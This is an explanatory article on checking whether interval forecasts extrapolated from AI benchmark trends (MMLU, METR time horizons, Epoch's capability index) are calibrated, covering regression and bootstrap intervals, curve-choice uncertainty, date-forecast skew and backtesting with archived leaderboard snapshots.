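# Testing the calibration of forecasts extrapolated from public AI benchmark trends

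## What a benchmark forecast with an interval claims

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, with a rule for scoring the answers, on which people compare AI systems. The best scores have risen regularly enough that forecasters extend the past trend and attach a range to the result. For example, a forecaster might give a 90% probability that the best score at the end of next June will lie between 77% and 85%. People can check forecasts like this sooner than most predictions about AI. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the policy institute RAND, that nobody can assess a track record on predicting artificial general intelligence (roughly, systems that do most economically valuable work at least as well as people), because it has not arrived. Benchmark results come in every few months, and with enough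 of them one can check whether the ranges labelled "90%" contained nine results in ten.

### Benchmarks and record scores

MMLU, a typical benchmark, has about 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and a system's score is the percentage it gets right. When MMLU came out in 2020, OpenAI's language model GPT-3 scored about 43%, compared with roughly 90% for human experts. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023, and many leading systems have since scored in the high 80s, so the test barely separates them. Researchers call this saturation, and Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often reach it within two years of release.

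A leaderboard is a public table of systems and their scores. Forecasters usually care about its record score, or state of the art, which is the best score that any system has reached by a given date. The record never falls unless the table is corrected. It stays flat for weeks or months, then rises when a developer releases something better. One system can earn several scores depending on how long its operator lets it reason, so there has to be a convention for which score counts as its best. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, keeps the highest one when it combines benchmarks.

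### The S-curve and the logit scale

On a new and difficult benchmark almost every system fails almost everything, and the record creeps along near the floor. Once systems come within reach of the middling tasks it climbs quickly. Then only the hardest questions remain, along with the faulty ones, and the curve flattens. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, express the S-shape with a simple formula:

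$$\text{score}(m,b)=\sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ is larger when the benchmark's tasks are similar in difficulty. A model whose capability equals $D_b$ scores 50%.

Solving for the part inside the brackets gives the logit of the score $p$:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p}=\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)$$

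If the capability of the best systems grows at a constant rate, so does the right-hand side, and the S-curve becomes a straight line on the logit scale. Forecasters therefore often fit their trend on that scale and convert back to percentages afterwards. A step of 0.5 on the logit scale takes a score from 50% to 62%, but from 90% only to 94%. Converting back can also make intervals uneven, and it keeps them below 100%. A range of 0.7 either side of a 90% forecast becomes 82% to 95%, which extends further below the forecast than above it.

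The straight line is an approximation, and it is most likely to fail at the ends of the score range. Random guessing earns 25% on a test with four options per question, so the floor is above zero, and errors in the answer key put the ceiling below 100%. Epoch AI rescales scores to correct for both. It estimated that 43% of the problems in the easier tiers of the first version of FrontierMath, its benchmark of hard mathematics, contained errors. A forecaster who extended an S-curve to a raw score of 100% on that version would have predicted a score that correct mathematics could not achieve. While every system scores near zero, the data hardly constrain when the steep part of the curve will begin.

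### Time horizons and capability indices

Saturation limits how long a trend on any single benchmark can last, so much recent forecasting uses two other measures that have no ceiling at 100%.

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, introduced the time horizon. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed skilled people on software and research tasks that ranged from a few seconds to many hours of work. They then ran each AI system about eight times on every task and fitted a curve for its chance of success:

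$$p_{\text{success}}=\sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h-\log t)\big)$$

where $t$ is the time the task takes a person and $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. The fitted value $h$ is the 50% time horizon, the length of task at which the system succeeds half the time. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, state the general definition: take the curve that gives the probability of success for each human time, and read off the human time at which it equals the chosen probability.

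METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a time horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long an AI system works on its own, as the name might suggest. A two-hour horizon also does not mean that the system has an even chance on each two-hour task. GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

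Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, so its logarithm plotted against time is a straight line. Equal distances along that line need not be equally hard to cover, though. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Measuring a long horizon also requires long tasks, and in May 2026 METR added a warning that its values above 16 hours were unreliable. METR's next major update came in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The update added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

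The other measure is a capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one number per system. Ho and colleagues fitted their S-curve formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, estimating the models' capabilities and the benchmarks' difficulties together. This puts two models on the same scale even if they took different tests, as long as other models' scores link those tests. The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary. On the continuously updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores exactly 130 and GPT-5 exactly 150. Epoch AI reports that the highest score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024.

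A benchmark forecast is a claim only about the measure the forecaster picks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with data from inside two AI companies. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. This is a serious objection to reading a benchmark trend as a forecast of useful work. It doesn't affect whether an interval for the next benchmark result is good, because a forecaster could predict benchmark results very well and useful work very badly.

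### Confidence, prediction and credible intervals

Forecasters publish at least three different things under the name of interval, and only some of them are claims about a future result.

A confidence interval is a range for an estimated quantity, such as the slope of a trend. Kwa and colleagues estimated the doubling time of the horizon at 212 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. They calculated the interval by resampling their tasks and runs thousands of times, so it shows how much the estimate might have changed with a different sample. Current scores can also have confidence intervals. Epoch AI's figure for Claude Fable 5, which set the record on its index in June 2026, is 162.5, with a 90% interval of 159.3 to 165.8. That interval describes the uncertainty in an existing system's score, so the next record may well fall outside it without making the interval wrong.

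A prediction interval, such as the 77% to 85% for next June, is a range meant to contain a future observation with a stated probability. It must account for both the uncertainty in the trend and the scatter of individual results around it, so it is wider than the confidence interval for the trend line at the same date. More data can shrink the confidence interval almost to nothing but does not remove the scatter.

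A subjective credible interval expresses what a person believes, whether or not they used a formula. Someone who has heard that a large developer is delaying its next model might assign an 80% probability to a record score between 74% and 81%, a lower range than the trend alone would suggest. One can test that interval in the same way as a prediction interval from a fitted curve, because both assign a probability to an observable result.

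In practice, forecasters use these labels loosely. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated their trend to a horizon of one working month (167 hours) and gave an "80% confidence interval" of late 2028 to early 2031 for the release date of the first system to reach it. The spread reflects noise in the past data and some choices of method, though readers may naturally take it for a prediction interval because a release date is something people will observe. Kwa and colleagues warn that it leaves out future changes in the trend and doubts about real-world relevance, which account for most of their uncertainty. Anyone testing published intervals must first establish whether the forecaster offered a prediction.

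### Calibration and sharpness

An interval's nominal level is the probability the forecaster gives that it will contain the result. Coverage is the share of intervals in a set that turned out to contain the result. A forecaster is well calibrated when the two agree at every level, so half of the 50% intervals and nine tenths of the 90% intervals should contain the result. If the 90% intervals always contain the result, the forecaster is also poorly calibrated, because those intervals are too wide.

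A single miss doesn't refute a 90% interval, because a well-calibrated forecaster expects to miss one time in ten. Across ten such forecasts on unrelated questions, the chance of at least one miss is 65% and the chance of two or more is 26%, so neither result is strong evidence against the forecaster. Four or more misses would happen to a well-calibrated forecaster only about 1.3% of the time, so it would be reasonable to conclude that the intervals were too narrow. However, benchmark results are rarely unrelated. One strong new model can break ten records in a week, and ten misses are then closer to a single piece of evidence. A single result can be strong evidence against a forecast if the forecaster published a whole distribution and the result landed where it had almost no probability. For example, the 2022 record on MATH, a set of competition problems, landed far outside the distribution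 that forecasters had given.

Calibration alone is easy to achieve and of little use. A forecaster who gives a range of 0% to 100% nine times, and a range that is certainly wrong the tenth time, has exactly 90% coverage but has told nobody anything. Forecasts also need sharpness, which means narrow intervals. Sharpness depends only on the forecasts, so one can measure it before any results are in, but it is a merit only if the forecaster's coverage holds up.

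### Forecasting a score and forecasting a date

One common form of forecast fixes the date and predicts the score. Ho and colleagues, for example, extended their trend of 0.55 capability units a year to about 4.4 units in October 2028. The other form fixes the score and predicts the date, as Kwa and colleagues did with the one-month horizon. For a record, which never falls, these are two views of the same thing. If $R_t$ is the record at time $t$ and $T_s$ is the date on which it first reaches $s$, then

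$$P(T_s\le t)=P(R_t\ge s)$$

and a full set of forecasts in one form determines the other. On an index that rises by 14 points a year, an uncertainty of 3.5 points in the score corresponds to about three months in the date.

An error in the trend's growth rate can move a forecast date much further than an error in the current level. In one of Kwa and colleagues' examples, a system with a horizon of 39 minutes and a doubling time of 218 days is eight doublings, or 4.8 years, short of a one-month horizon. If the true horizon were half as long, the date would slip by 0.6 years. If the true doubling time were twice as long, it would slip by 4.8 years. If a benchmark's faulty questions keep scores below the chosen threshold, the date may never come, so the interval should have no upper end.

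A score forecast resolves on a date known in advance, while a date forecast resolves when a model reaches the threshold. Date forecasts whose thresholds are reached early therefore resolve first, so a sample of only those resolved so far is biased towards fast progress.

### Who relies on the intervals

Sarma and colleagues list government agencies, AI companies, research funders and investors among those who plan around AI forecasts. Many developers have formally committed to choosing safety measures based on their systems' measured capabilities, so they need to know roughly when a system will reach a capability threshold. Nguyen and Fithian add that METR's plot has presumably persuaded many people that investments in AI will bring returns, and that it helped spur advocacy for a slowdown.

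An interval that is too narrow harms these readers more than a central estimate that is somewhat off, because they use the interval to decide which cases they can ignore. An agency that took "late 2028 to early 2031" at face value would have had little reason to be ready in 2027. Yet when Kwa and colleagues extrapolated from the 2024–2025 data alone, half of the probability fell in 2027 and early 2028. According to Sarma and colleagues, the harm from being unprepared is that dangerous capabilities are in use without safeguards. An interval that wrongly excludes slow progress also does harm, by diverting money from present problems and prompting premature rules that favour large incumbents.

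Narrow intervals can also produce false alarms. Analysts watch for results above the trend as a sign that progress has sped up, but ordinary scatter can look much the same. When Ho and colleagues ran their detector on simulated data that contained no acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time on average. Sometimes progress has sped up. Epoch AI dates a 90% acceleration in the best index score to April 2024, and EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports a similar finding from Anthropic's in-house index, though the cause is uncertain.

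## How a fitted trend produces an interval and what it leaves out

Most extrapolated intervals come from ordinary regression. The forecaster fits a line to past records, measures how far the records fall from it, and uses both to calculate a range for a later date. For example, suppose someone noted the record score on an invented benchmark at the end of every June and December, eight times in all, the last time in June.

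| Half-year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record score | 11.9% | 15.4% | 25.0% | 28.9% | 37.8% | 52.5% | 55.0% | 66.8% |
| Logit | −2.0 | −1.7 | −1.1 | −0.9 | −0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

The forecaster wants a 90% interval for the record next June, which is half-year 10.

### The line and its two intervals

Write $x_i$ for the half-years and $y_i$ for the logits. Their means are 4.5 and −0.65. Least squares picks the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the points, and its slope is

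$$b=\frac{\sum(x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)}{\sum(x_i-\bar x)^2}=\frac{16.2}{42}=0.386$$

per half-year, or 0.77 a year. At half-year 10 the line stands at $-0.65+0.386\times5.5=1.471$, which converts back to a score of 81.3%.

The squared distances of the eight logits from the line add up to 0.0714. Dividing by 6 (eight points minus two for the line's slope and intercept) gives a mean squared error of 0.0119. Its square root, $s=0.109$, measures the scatter around the line and is equivalent to a little under three percentage points near a score of 50%.

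Penn State's *Prediction Interval for a New Response*, a page of course notes, gives the two formulas side by side. The confidence interval for the height of the line at $x_h$ is

$$\hat y_h\pm t\,s\sqrt{\frac1n+\frac{(x_h-\bar x)^2}{\sum(x_i-\bar x)^2}}$$

and the prediction interval for a new observation there is

$$\hat y_h\pm t\,s\sqrt{1+\frac1n+\frac{(x_h-\bar x)^2}{\sum(x_i-\bar x)^2}}$$

The multiplier $t$ comes from Student's t distribution, which accounts for the uncertainty in estimating the scatter from few points. For a 90% interval with eight points, it is 1.943. The extra 1 under the second root accounts for the scatter of the new result itself. The last term widens the interval for extrapolation. It grows with the square of the distance from the middle of the data and is 0.720 at half-year 10, compared with 0.125 for $1/n$.

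The confidence interval is 1.471 ± 0.195 on the logit scale, or 78.2% to 84.1%. Only the prediction interval, 1.471 ± 0.288, or 76.6% to 85.3%, is a forecast of next June's record.

According to Penn State, both formulas require a linear relationship, independent and normally distributed errors with equal variance, and a value of $x_h$ within the scope of the model. A forecast breaks the last condition by definition, since half-year 10 is later than every point in the data. Normality matters more for the prediction interval than for the confidence interval, because a single new result can fall anywhere in the error distribution, including its tails. The evidence for normality in real benchmark data is mixed. When Ho and colleagues examined the residuals of their capability trend, one standard test found no departure from a normal distribution, but three others did.

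### What the formula omits

The interval's 90% coverage holds if the true trend is a straight line on the logit scale and stays the same for another year. Relaxing these assumptions even slightly changes the interval a lot.

The width of the interval depends on the choice of curve. Adding a squared term to the line fitted to the invented series lets the trend bend, but the bend is tiny and reduces the squared error by only 3%, so most forecasters would drop the term. Keeping it barely moves the central forecast, to 79.9%, but doubles the width of the prediction interval, which becomes 69.5% to 87.5%. The straight line's interval is narrower largely because the forecaster has assumed that the curvature is exactly zero, which eight points can't establish.

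A trend break is a more serious problem, because the past data may contain no sign of it. If the growth rate doubled right after the last record, the line would reach 90.4% next June, well above the interval. If the rate halved, the line would reach 74.8%, just below the interval. If there were a one-in-five chance of such a change, with doubling and halving equally likely, the 90% interval would contain the result only about 75% of the time.

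Breaks of this size do happen. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight curves on four measures of progress. On three of the measures (Epoch's own capability index, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks), two lines fit best, one for reasoning models and one for all other models. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. A forecaster can include the chance of another break in an interval, but has to judge how often breaks occur and how large they are from perhaps one past example.

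The interval leaves out only part of the error in the scores. Random error in past scores scatters the points around the line, so $s$ already includes it. The formula misses errors concentrated in the newest scores, which influence the forecast most. In the invented series, the last record has a weight of 0.58 in the forecast a year ahead. If that record were five points too high, say because the developer had tested its system under unusually generous settings, correcting it would lower the forecast by two points.

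METR's intervals for its time horizons leave out some of the error. In *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, a note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa gives the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 as 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Earlier systems had error bars of about a factor of two in each direction, but the newest ones are harder to measure because they succeed on most of the tasks. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, also for METR (2026), Alexander Barry examines noise in the human times, which the error bars don't include. About 80% of single timed attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and for tasks that nobody has timed, 80% of the researchers' guesses fall within a factor of four. The lengths of the tasks that appear longest are probably overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the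 best systems. Barry's rough correction would cut Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of about 12 hours by 25–40%, though he stresses how uncertain the correction is. An overestimate that affects only the latest systems makes the trend look steeper.

Because a record stays flat between releases, irregular release dates cause forecasts to miss even when the trend is right. The fitted line puts the invented benchmark at 74.8% this December. If the next strong model slips from June to July, the record at the end of June may still be 74.8%, and the forecast misses even though progress has not slowed. A half-yearly table hides this risk when every past half-year happened to include a release. If the fit instead uses one point per record-setting model, a burst of releases can look like faster progress. To check for this, Epoch AI prepared its data in four ways, including a daily series that interpolates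 between records, and its main conclusions held in all four.

The interval also doesn't account for a benchmark ceiling below 100%. Suppose faulty questions prevent any system from scoring above 90% on the invented benchmark. Rescaling the scores to that ceiling and refitting gives a line that fits the data almost as well as before, but the forecast for next June drops to 77.6%, with an interval of 74% to 81%. Three years after the last record, the original formula gives a narrow interval of 93% to 97%, entirely above the ceiling. Time horizons have the same problem at high success rates. Kwa notes that if broken tasks limited success to 98%, the estimated 99% horizon of every system would be zero.

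### The bootstrap

Many forecasters use the bootstrap, which computes the interval by repeated simulation instead of a formula. The analyst draws a new dataset at random from the old one, with replacement, so some observations appear more than once and others not at all. The analyst then refits the curve, extrapolates it, and repeats the whole process thousands of times. The middle 90% of the extrapolated values is the interval.

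The meaning of that interval depends on what the analyst resamples. In the invented series, the analyst can randomly reassign the eight distances from the line to points along it and refit. The spread of the refitted lines gives a confidence interval. To get a prediction interval, the analyst must also add a random distance to each extrapolated value. That gives roughly 78% to 84.5%, about a quarter narrower on the logit scale than the formula's interval. With so few points, the distances from a fitted line understate the true scatter, and the simple bootstrap has no equivalent of the $t$ multiplier to compensate.

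METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025), a version of the original time-horizon paper, uses 10,000 resamples, each of which draws families of similar tasks, then tasks within each family, then individual runs. Grouping the tasks matters because a system that solves one crossword task will probably solve the next. An easy draw of tasks raises every system's horizon at once, so the errors are strongly correlated between systems. The slope of the trend is therefore better determined than any single point on it.

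Resampling tasks estimates how much the result would differ on another set of tasks of the same kind. A forecast of the next published score usually concerns the same tasks, so this variation may be irrelevant. It becomes relevant when the benchmark's owner replaces tasks or adds new ones.

The bootstrap has the same gaps as the formula. Every resample comes from the same past period, so none contains a later break in the trend. The analyst also fits the same kind of curve each time, and any mistake in the method recurs in every resample, so resampling can't reveal it. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake of this kind in how it fitted success rates, and Barry reports that the correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

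The interval also leaves out errors that consistently run in one direction. The sensitivity analysis in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* multiplies each task's human time by a separate random factor, and the effects largely cancel over many tasks. But the human times for most of the longer tasks are estimates rather than measurements. Kwa acknowledges that if researchers consistently estimate these times too high or too low, METR could be misjudging how much progress accelerated in 2025.

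Analyses differ on how much the choice of success curve matters. Barry tried eleven alternatives on Claude Opus 4.6 and got 50% horizons that varied by a factor of about 1.5, generally inside METR's wide interval. Nguyen and Fithian let difficulty rise unevenly with human time, using one flexible curve shared by all systems. For some systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, their estimates fell outside METR's 95% intervals. The two results are compatible because the newest systems' intervals are so wide that almost any reasonable method stays within them, while the older systems' intervals are narrow enough that changing the curve can move an estimate outside them.

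### An interval for the slope, extended three years

The forecast in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* has a published interval that covers only one source of uncertainty. Ho and colleagues estimated a slope of 0.55 capability units a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. They forecast a capability of about 4.4 units in October 2028, three years ahead, and converted it into a time horizon to make it easier to interpret. The result was about 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks.

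One can work out what that interval contains. GPT-5, the best model at the time, had an estimated capability of 2.65. Three years of growth at 0.45 units a year brings it to 4.00, and at 0.67 to 4.66. Ho and colleagues' conversion formula,

$$\text{time horizon in minutes}=\exp(3.69\,C_m-4.58)$$

turns these into 2.6 and 30 weeks of 168 hours, exactly the published ends. So the interval reflects uncertainty about the slope and nothing else. It leaves out the scatter of individual models around the trend. It also treats the conversion as exact, although the conversion explained only 85% of the variation in the (logarithmic) horizons it was based on.

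The slope itself is less certain than the published interval of 0.45 to 0.67 suggests, because some of the other analyses Ho and colleagues ran gave slopes outside it. When they allowed for the April 2024 acceleration, growth was 0.352 units a year before it and 0.689 after. When they included the sparser data from before 2023, the slope fell to 0.42, with a 95% interval of 0.37 to 0.46, and the forecast for 2028 dropped to about 3.8 units. Fitting the model to random subsets of the benchmarks gave slopes from 0.43 to 0.64, so the choice of benchmarks alone produces a spread nearly as wide as the published interval.

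Ho and colleagues call the forecast naive and say that a slowdown in computing power or AI-assisted research could overturn it.

### Four curves through the same data

The clearest demonstration of the curve problem uses METR's data. In *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Moss (2026) fitted a statistical model to the individual task results. The model estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each AI system together, and allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. Moss fitted it with four shapes for the growth of ability over time: a straight line, which corresponds to the steady doubling that METR originally reported; a quadratic, which speeds up; a power law, which can speed up or slow down; and a saturating curve, which levels off.

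All four curves fit the existing results about equally well, but their forecasts differed. Their scores for predicting held-out data were within about six points of each other, and their success probabilities were almost equally accurate. The table gives the mean date at which each curve reaches a 50% time horizon of one working month, and the mean date at which it reaches 125 years, a level some forecasters associate with fully automated coding. The 95% credible intervals in brackets combine the data with the model's starting assumptions.

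| Curve | One month | 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Sep 2028 (Mar 2028 – May 2029) | Jul 2032 (Jun 2031 – Oct 2033) |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 – Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (Jul 2028 – Mar 2032) |
| Power law | Jan 2028 (May 2027 – Jan 2029) | Jun 2030 (Dec 2028 – Jan 2033) |
| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

The linear and quadratic dates are ten months apart for the nearer threshold and more than two and a half years apart for the further one. A forecaster who used only the line would give a 14-month interval for the one-month horizon. An interval that covered all three rising curves would span 26 months and still leave out the possibility that progress levels off first. A forecaster can average the curves, but because they fit the data almost equally well, the weights have to come from prior beliefs. Moss also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. The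 estimate of that date stayed where the starting assumptions had put it, so the data contained almost no information about it.

These intervals are too narrow even for a given curve, as Moss says, because the analysis treats the human task times as known exactly.

In Epoch AI's comparison using results from 2023 onward, curves that allow acceleration did better than a single straight line on three of four measures. This doesn't contradict Moss, who did not fit a line with a break and whose main dataset began around the time the trend changed. But several accelerating curves did nearly as well as the best one, and Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

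The way an analyst measures errors also affects which curve seems to fit. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's horizons and put its turning point in June 2025. They minimised squared errors in the horizon itself, whereas METR fits its logarithm. Without the logarithm, a ten-minute error counts the same for a two-hour horizon as for a ten-minute one, so the few most recent systems dominate the fit. An S-curve levels off at twice its height at the turning point. GPT-5, released two months after that point, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so the implied ceiling is about five hours at most. By March 2026 METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours. Ge and colleagues had said that they were only showing that existing forecasts were fragile, not offering a rigorous one, and Moss's results support that narrower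 claim.

### Why date intervals stretch towards late dates

In nearly every row of Moss's table the interval extends further after the mean date than before it. For the quadratic curve and the 125-year horizon, it runs 17 months early and 27 months late. This follows from the arithmetic of turning a score into a date. If a trend is at level $a$ now and rises by $b$ a year, it reaches a threshold $\ell$ after

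$$T=\frac{\ell-a}{b}$$

years. The uncertain slope is in the denominator, so an error that makes it smaller moves the date further than an equal error that makes it larger.

On the invented benchmark, a score of 90% is 1.50 logits above the end of the fitted line. At the fitted slope of 0.77 logits a year, the trend reaches that score in 1.94 years. If the true slope is 50% higher, the date comes 8 months sooner, and if it is 50% lower, the date comes 23 months later.

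The skew is mild when the data determine the slope well. The upper edge of the invented benchmark's 90% prediction interval reaches a score of 90% after 18.5 months, the fitted line reaches it after 23.3, and the lower edge after 28.8, so the late side of the interval is less than a month longer than the early side. The skew becomes severe when the forecaster is unsure of the curve's shape. Kwa gives an example from the AI Futures timelines model, in which one parameter for how quickly growth accelerates can move the arrival of an AI that automates coding from 2028 to 2050. If the plausible slopes include zero, the interval has no latest date.

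A date interval that extends the same number of months on either side of the central date therefore cuts off part of the late tail. To avoid this, the forecaster can set the ends of the date interval to the dates when the upper and lower edges of the score interval cross the threshold.

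## Rebuilding past forecasts from archived leaderboards

A backtest checks a forecasting method against outcomes that are already known, without waiting for new ones. The tester picks a past date, called the forecast origin, makes the forecast the method would have produced using only information available by then, and compares it with what happened. The time from the origin to the outcome is the lead time. The tester repeats this from many origins and measures coverage, the share of forecast intervals that contain the actual outcome.

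### The procedure

Forecasters call this a rolling-origin backtest. For record scores on a benchmark, it goes as follows:

1. Fix the method in advance: the benchmark, the curve, the nominal level and the lead times.
2. Choose the origins, for example the last day of every June and December once there are at least five records.
3. For the earliest origin, load the data vintage, which is the leaderboard exactly as it stood on that day.
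4. Work out the record scores from that table, using a fixed rule for which results count.
5. Fit the curve to those records and nothing else.
6. Issue an interval for each lead time.
7. Compare each interval with the record on its target date, then move the origin forward and go back to step 3.

The rule in step 4 matters because sources report different scores for the same system. Anthropic reported that its October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 65% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, while Epoch AI got an average of 55% over 16 runs of its own. A series that switches between developers' figures and independent runs can jump ten points even if no new system has been released.

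The invented benchmark from the previous section has eight half-yearly records. If each forecast needs at least five records and looks one year ahead, only two origins, half-years 5 and 6, have known outcomes, because the forecast from half-year 7 doesn't resolve until this December. From half-year 6, the tester can fit the line to all six records (an expanding window) or to the latest five (a sliding window).

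| Origin | Records used | Forecast | 90% interval | Record a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-year 5 | 1–5 | 57.0% | 47.5% to 65.9% | 55.0% |
| Half-year 6, expanding | 1–6 | 69.5% | 61.5% to 76.4% | 66.8% |
| Half-year 6, sliding | 2–6 | 70.3% | 59.5% to 79.2% | 66.8% |

Every interval contains the outcome, but this is weak evidence of calibration. Intervals that covered only half of all outcomes would succeed twice in a row a quarter of the time if the two forecasts were independent, and the half-year overlap between the forecast periods weakens the evidence further. The intervals are also much wider than the 76.6% to 85.3% that the forecaster now wants to publish, partly because they rest on fewer records. A backtest with an expanding window therefore checks the method when it had less data and produced wider intervals than it does for the current forecast.

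A sliding window keeps the number of records constant by dropping the oldest ones. Suppose progress on a benchmark doubled from 0.4 to 0.8 logits per half-year after the sixth record. Two years later, a line through all ten records would have a slope of 0.57, while a line through the last five would have a slope of 0.8. But if the rate of progress had not changed, the sliding window would give a noisier slope, as the wider interval in the last row shows. Nobody can know at the origin which window will do better, so the tester should choose one beforehand or report both.

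### Data vintages

Loading the right vintage is usually the hardest step. Write $y_{t\mid v}$ for the record at date $t$ according to the leaderboard as it stood on date $v$. A forecaster at origin $o$ had

$$y_{1\mid o},\;y_{2\mid o},\;\dots,\;y_{o\mid o}$$

whereas a tester who downloads the table today gets $y_{1\mid \text{today}}$ and so on. The two series differ whenever someone has since added, corrected or removed a result.

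Economists have dealt with revised data for decades, because governments keep revising figures such as GDP long after first publishing them. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia maintains a Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists, in which each column, or vintage, holds the history of a series as it looked at one past date. The earliest vintage is from 1965. The St. Louis Fed runs a similar archive called ALFRED. To test how a method would have forecast from 1990, an economist uses the 1990 column. Company accounts are not always archived this way. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Enron, which drastically changed its earnings for 1998 to 2001 after the fact. Many databases no longer hold the original values, so a backtest that uses them to simulate investing in 2000 relies on numbers that weren't available at the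 time.

The same thing can easily happen with a leaderboard. Suppose the system behind the invented benchmark's sixth record, 52.5%, came out in late June but nobody ran it on the benchmark until August, so the leaderboard still showed 45% on 30 June. Today's table dates the 52.5% record to June, and a tester who uses that table gets the forecast of 69.5% for a year later. With the June vintage, the forecast is 64.1%, with an interval of 57.1% to 70.5%. The outcome of 66.8% falls inside both intervals, but a forecaster on 30 June could have made only the forecast of 64.1%.

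### Archives a tester can use

The fullest public record of past leaderboards comes from Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. Visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and the site converts the votes into ratings. Arena (2026) released the history of its leaderboards as a public dataset in April. The dataset goes back to May 2023 and gives the date Arena published each entry, so a tester can filter by date to get a vintage.

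Testers can check that history against independent copies. On Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data, the user mathewhe (2025) keeps *LMSYS Chatbot Arena ELO Scores*, a copy whose main version is updated to the latest ratings, while versions tagged with a date stay fixed. Wu Long's *I Built an Auto-Updating Archive of Every AI Arena Leaderboard* describes a program that saves all the boards every day in folders named by date. The commit history (the log of saved changes) of LMArena's *chatbot-arena-leaderboard* (2025) has updates every few days from December 2024 to early January 2025. Testers cannot recompute old ratings from all the votes, because Arena releases only a fraction of its data, according to its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026).

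Hugging Face ran the Open LLM Leaderboard, which tested thousands of freely downloadable models on the same benchmarks, and has closed both versions of it. The *Open LLM Leaderboard Archive* holds the older version's results, last updated in July 2024. For the later version, the newest per-model files that Hugging Face lists are from March 2025. Both sets of results show the leaderboard's final state. In the forum thread *Archived versions of Open LLM Leaderboard*, a user asked for the rankings as they had stood one or two weeks earlier, and someone replied that no ready-made method existed but that the data probably survived in the commit history. A tester would have to restore each past state from that history. Even the final state can be hard to find. In *Archive of the last leaderboard*, a user who had relied on the old board for work complained that it had vanished in the upgrade, and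 learned that the blog and documentation gave its new location.

Papers with Code collected record scores from published research on many benchmarks until Meta shut it down in July 2025, according to CodeSOTA's *Papers with Code · Shutdown record*. The data remain on GitHub, where Coursera dates the last update to 8 September 2025, and Hugging Face's *paperswithcode Archive* holds a copy that includes the evaluation tables. Neither will grow, and for a backtest the export amounts to a single vintage from 2025. It links results to papers, whose dates are a fair guide to when a score became public, but it doesn't record when someone added each score to the table. The Allen Institute for AI's *Leaderboards* also stopped accepting submissions in 2025, though the institute planned to keep past results visible.

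Epoch AI's *AI Benchmarking Hub* (2024) combines the group's own test runs with results from outside leaderboards and gives a source for each data point. The hub is still growing, and its recommended citation includes the date of access. Its download page offers the current files, so anyone who wants last year's table needs a copy saved at the time.

Researchers have started to make such copies deliberately. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) uses a snapshot of the company Artificial Analysis's leaderboard from 6 July 2026, with 548 model configurations. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) uses a download from the same company on 3 September, with 643 rows. The counts are only roughly comparable because one came from the web page and the other from a data interface. Both papers publish a SHA-256 hash, a short code computed from the whole file. Changing even one score changes the code, so readers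 can check that they have the same version.

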